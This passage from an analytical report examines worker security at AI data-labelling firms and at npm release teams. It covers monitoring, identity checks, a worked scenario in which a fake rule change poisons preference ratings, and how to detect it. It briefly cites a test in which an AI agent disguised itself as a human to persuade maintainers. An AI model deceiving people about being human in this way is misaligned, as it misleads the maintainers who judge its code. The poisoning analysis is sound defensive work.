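Companies differ on which messages a worker should trust. CrowdGen writes only from two email domains and never uses WhatsApp, while Mercor contacts people by email, text message and WhatsApp. Someone who works for both cannot use one company's rule to judge messages from the other.

Workers can more easily follow a rule about where a request appears than one about who sent it. CrowdGen promises never to ask for identifying information outside its own site. Mercor tells contractors that a work-trial contract is genuine if it appears in the Offers tab of their account and they have also received an email. A fake recruiter can easily send the email, but would have to get into Mercor's systems to change the Offers tab. These rules protect workers' money and documents, but no published test shows how many workers know about them.

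### Identity checks and monitoring

Most of the other protections check the worker. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier replied in general terms, without figures, that besides identity verification it uses "a layered system of technical safeguards", including fraud detection and "real-time behavioral signals", and that it continuously tests and improves this system.

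Outlier asked AlgorithmWatch's reporters for an identity document, and they found one account trader complaining of blocked accounts, but workers in Kenya still appeared to be using Canadian and Italian accounts. The checks evidently stop some impostors and miss others, and nobody outside the company knows what share they catch.

Mercor checks contractors' identities, qualifications and criminal records, and allows each person one account in their own name. On nearly every contract it also requires Insightful, a time-tracking program. According to Mercor's conduct policy, Insightful takes a small number of screenshots an hour while the timer runs and collects signals that help confirm the work is genuine. Since 17 July 2026 Mercor has also blocked sign-ins through VPNs and similar services, which hide where a connection comes from, with no individual exceptions. Under Meridial's *Privacy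 Policy*, the company may record a contractor's full screen and use the camera to check facial geometry, eye movements and presence, though the company says only designated quality and compliance staff can see the screen recordings.

These measures make it harder to work on a borrowed account, and therefore harder to enter a project chat under someone else's name. They don't stop fake recruiters, who never sign in.

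### Client material and the ratings themselves

Mercor forbids contractors to share project material outside approved internal channels. This rule mainly restrains honest people, whereas giving each worker access only to the documents she needs also limits what a thief can take from her account. Scale AI's open files showed that a company can require secrecy agreements without limiting access.

Companies protect ratings with qualification tests, gold questions and repeated ratings. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who had commissioned data work through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Appen. Many used improvised tests to screen workers. The researchers argue that these tests are neither reliable nor valid, so they may give inconsistent results or measure something other than skill. Students conducted most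 of the interviews, which took place between November 2022 and January 2023. Practice at the large data-labelling companies may have improved since.

| Measure | Who describes using it | Outside evidence | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Outlier, Mercor | Exists at Outlier, but some workers appear to use other people's accounts | Access to projects |
| Fraud detection | Outlier | A trader said he had lost 40 accounts | Access to projects |
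| Screen and time monitoring | Mercor, Meridial | None | The client's money; access to projects |
| Blocking disguised connections | Mercor | None | Access to projects |
| Confidentiality rules | Mercor | Scale AI's open files show how access can fail | Client material |
| Gold questions and repeated ratings | Common practice | Calculations suggest they catch careless raters and miss a shared false rule | Ratings |
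| Official contact channels | Mercor, CrowdGen | None | Workers' money and documents; to some extent ratings |

### The case for monitoring and the case against

Mercor argues that monitoring protects both sides, because clients can see that the work is genuine and honest experts get credit for it. This is partly convincing, since a client that pays for a doctor's judgement needs to know that a doctor gave it, and the trade in accounts shows that someone else sometimes does the work. Records of working time can also help a contractor who disputes her pay.

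The figures offered in support are weaker. Insightful, which makes and sells the software, says in *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling* that the product prevents fraud that could cost Mercor up to $9 million a week. Spread over 30,000 contractors, that is $300 each per week, or more than eight hours of false time at $35 an hour. Fraud could reach that total only if cheating were very common or some contractors billed for enormous numbers of hours. The $9 million is a maximum, and Insightful publishes no calculation for it.

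Workers object mainly to the data that monitoring collects. Mercor says Insightful does not access personal files unless contractors open them while the timer is running, so a screenshot can capture a bank statement opened during a task. If 30,000 contractors each worked ten hours a week and Insightful took three screenshots an hour (illustrative figures), Mercor would collect 900,000 screenshots a week. Many would show a client's tasks and instructions, so monitoring meant to protect clients also creates a second copy of their confidential information.

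The lawsuits that followed the Mercor breach make a similar complaint. They allege that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitors contractors' computers, shares the data with clients, and uses recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". Insightful advertises that its software lets both Mercor and its AI-lab clients see what workers are doing. That makes some sharing with clients more likely, but it does not show that clients received screenshots or that anyone broke the law.

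Strict enforcement also makes an impostor's threats more believable. Mercor can pause the contract of someone who signs in through a VPN, and its list of forbidden services includes iCloud Private Relay, an Apple feature that is on by default for many subscribers, so a contractor can break the rule without knowing it. Mercor can also deduct hours it considers unproductive, although contractors can dispute the deduction. If a project team removes a contractor, support staff cannot overturn the decision. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that suspensions are common. Rothschild and colleagues describe how clients can reject sound work and get it for free, which gives workers another reason to believe an unexplained penalty.

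A company could reduce this risk by promising never to announce a suspension by message alone. Rise Works, which is not a labelling company, tells its users that it will never threaten by email to deactivate or freeze their accounts immediately. Mercor already shows some paused contractors a task on their home page that lets them restore access, so it could tell everyone to look there and ignore any notice that doesn't match.

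Complicated sign-ins are another drawback. Mercor is moving Insightful to a single company login. Contractors who have moved enter a Mercor email address in the app, then a personal address and a different password in the browser, and the program they download is called Workpuls rather than Insightful. Mercor admits that the two logins confuse most people. Contractors used to this would have little reason to suspect an extra login page.

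On balance, identity checks seem justified for expert work and for projects with sensitive instructions. The case for constant screenshots as a defence against social engineering is much weaker. Screenshots may catch a contractor who cheats, but a deceived contractor works normal hours, on her own account, at a normal pace.

### A false rule change, hour by hour

Suppose 100 raters each compare 12 pairs of answers an hour. At 10:00 a message in the project's Slack channel, apparently from the project lead, reverses the rating rule for a subject that makes up one in twelve pairs and gives raters until 11:00 to comply or leave the project. The attacker may be using a rater's stolen account with the lead's name and photo on it, or may have taken over the lead's own account.

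| When | Measure | Attacker uses a rater's account | Attacker uses the lead's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00 | Phishing-resistant login | Stops a stolen password, but not a borrowed account | Stops a stolen password, but not malware on the lead's computer |
| 10:00 | Only leads can post announcements | Stops the message | No help |
| By 10:15 | A rater contacts the lead through the onboarding document | Catches it if the lead answers | Fails if the attacker also controls the lead's email |
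| By 10:30 | Raters report the message | Two or three reports, at the rates in Lain's study | Probably fewer, because the account is genuine |
| 11:00 | New rules wait a day and need a second lead's approval | Catches it | Catches it unless the second lead is fooled too |
| After 11:00 | The company compares ratings before and after the message | Catches it within about an hour if it tracks each subject | The same |

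A false rule change is harder to catch when it comes from the project lead's own account. Mercor contractors reach Slack, Google Workspace and other company tools through the same login service. If leads do too, one stolen session might give an attacker both the lead's chat account and the email account a rater would write to for confirmation. Support staff would be a separate channel, but at Mercor they can't confirm project changes, so the only person with authority to confirm the rule might be the one whose account the attacker controls. Naming a second person on each project who can confirm changes would solve this cheaply.

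Gold questions would reveal the attack slowly. If one comparison in ten is a gold question, the 100 raters answer about 120 of them in an hour, and about ten of those concern the affected subject. If 60% of the raters believe the message, about six raters get one wrong. Those errors would look like an attack to the company only if it compared them.

Comparing ratings over time works better if the company does it separately for each subject. On the 100 or so affected pairs, the false rule might cut the share of choices that favour the more cautious answer from 73% to about 45%. That is a drop of about 28 points, while chance would normally move the share by about nine. Across all 1,200 pairs, the share would drop by only 2.3 points, slightly less than the normal variation of 2.5. A company that watches only the overall average would probably miss the change.

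The monitoring software would notice nothing unusual, though its screenshots might later help show who had seen the message.

If 100 raters each spent 15 minutes checking the message, at $20 an hour, the checks would cost $500. If one paid person checked for everyone, it would cost $5. Redoing an hour of ratings from all 100 raters would cost $2,000. A company therefore saves money by paying one person to check, provided it also tells raters that they may wait for the answer without penalty.

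### What developers and governments ask of suppliers

Official guidance deals better with data that someone has altered than with data from people who were deceived. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. It also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI recommends that developers check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it.

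A labelling company could meet most of these requirements while its raters followed a false rule. Every rating would come from a verified worker and reach the developer unaltered, and the company could honestly certify that it knew of no problem. Of these measures, only examining the data might reveal the attack. A signed history of the rating rules would also help, because the developer could then see whether a change in the ratings followed an approved change in the rules.

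The security requirements in the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly concerned theft of model weights, which raters never handle. Neither document set rules for how a data-labelling company should confirm a change of instructions, though private contracts may include them.

### Release teams

Release teams protect a single decision, so it is easier to see whether each measure would have worked. The axios project already used trusted publishing for its main version. In trusted publishing, a project's automated build system proves its identity to the registry and receives short-lived permission to publish, so nobody has to store a long-lived password that an attacker could steal.

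Publishing through the build system did not stop the attackers because npm still accepted releases published directly from Saayman's account. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, found the evidence in the registry's public records. The last good version came from the build system and the first malicious one from the account, whose email address had also changed. An older branch of axios still used a long-lived token, a stored code that works like a password. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the attackers used such a token to publish both malicious versions. This conflicts with Tafani-Dereeper's reading of the records for the first version, but under either explanation the attackers bypassed the build system.

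The account also had two-factor login. Saayman at first suspected that someone had used a recovery code, but he later found that the attackers had controlled his computer. A second maintainer tried to help, but he had lower permissions and could not remove the hijacked account or stop it from undoing his fixes. Giving fewer people full control reduces the number of targets, but a project also needs a second person who can remove the first person's account.

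According to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*, Saayman wiped his devices and reset his logins after the attack, and the project began moving all its releases to trusted publishing and making published releases unchangeable. A contributor pointed out that npm, unlike Rust's registry, could not be set to reject releases published without trusted publishing.

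npm has since added several protections, though some were already planned before the attack. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), from May, introduced a queue in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. GitHub, which owns npm, recommends approving from a trusted device, and that matters because an attacker who controls the computer that built the release may not control the maintainer's phone. Since September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds, nobody can approve a waiting version until npm has scanned it for malware.

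But staging is optional, and npm lets the same person submit and approve a release. Maintainers can also approve up to 100 versions in a batch with one login check, which saves time for people with many packages but risks the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among programmers.

In July, npm also stopped running installation scripts from other people's packages unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The axios malware started through such a script. Around January 2027, tokens that skip two-factor login will no longer be able to publish directly.

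Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new package versions. Several package managers, the programs that install packages, can now ignore versions younger than a chosen age. According to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since version 11. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says a one-day wait would have prevented any harm from the recent attacks it examined on npm and PyPI packages. A longer wait isn't clearly better, because it also delays security fixes. The organisers of an October 2026 talk listed by OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, said that nobody had yet done an evidence-based analysis of how long the wait should be.

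If everyone waits to install new releases, malware could go undiscovered, but this seems not to have mattered much in the axios case. Outsiders first detected that attack about 40 minutes after publication, and researchers at a security company filed two of the reports that the attackers deleted. Companies that examine new releases do not need ordinary users to install them first.

| Measure | axios: stolen account | XZ Utils: trusted insider | AISI test: persuasion by a disguised agent |
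|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | Failed, because direct publishing stayed open | No help | No help |
| Approval from a separate device | Probably, if nobody could publish directly | No help | No help once a maintainer has accepted the code |
| Approval by a second person | Probably | Perhaps, though the backdoor was well hidden | Adds another reader |
| One-day wait by users | Yes, for those who waited | No; discovery took five weeks | Only if someone noticed within a day |
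| Installation scripts off | Yes, unless the user allowed them | No; the backdoor was in the software itself | Depends on the malicious code |
| Ban on AI-written code | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Little help, because the agent posed as a human |

Rules on AI-written contributions mostly help against agents that identify themselves. The matplotlib rule helped Shambaugh because the agent had done so. The Linux distribution Gentoo went further in 2024, banning contributions made with AI tools, partly over copyright and quality. A ban deprives a project of some useful help from honest contributors, who are the most likely to obey it.

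Not all maintainers welcome the technical measures. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, did not recommend trusted publishing for critical projects, according to Socket. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publishing set-up per package, so maintainers who released in several ways needed workarounds or kept a long-lived token. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) makes a more basic objection in its title. Requiring a second approver would address that objection better, but a volunteer who maintains a package alone has no one else to approve releases.

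AI companies can afford stricter controls than data-labelling companies. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights and allowed only approved software to run on staff computers. If these controls work as described, the two-person rule would hinder an attacker who had deceived a single engineer, and the software restriction would probably have blocked the false update that Saayman installed. A data-labelling company cannot easily impose that restriction on contractors who use their own computers.
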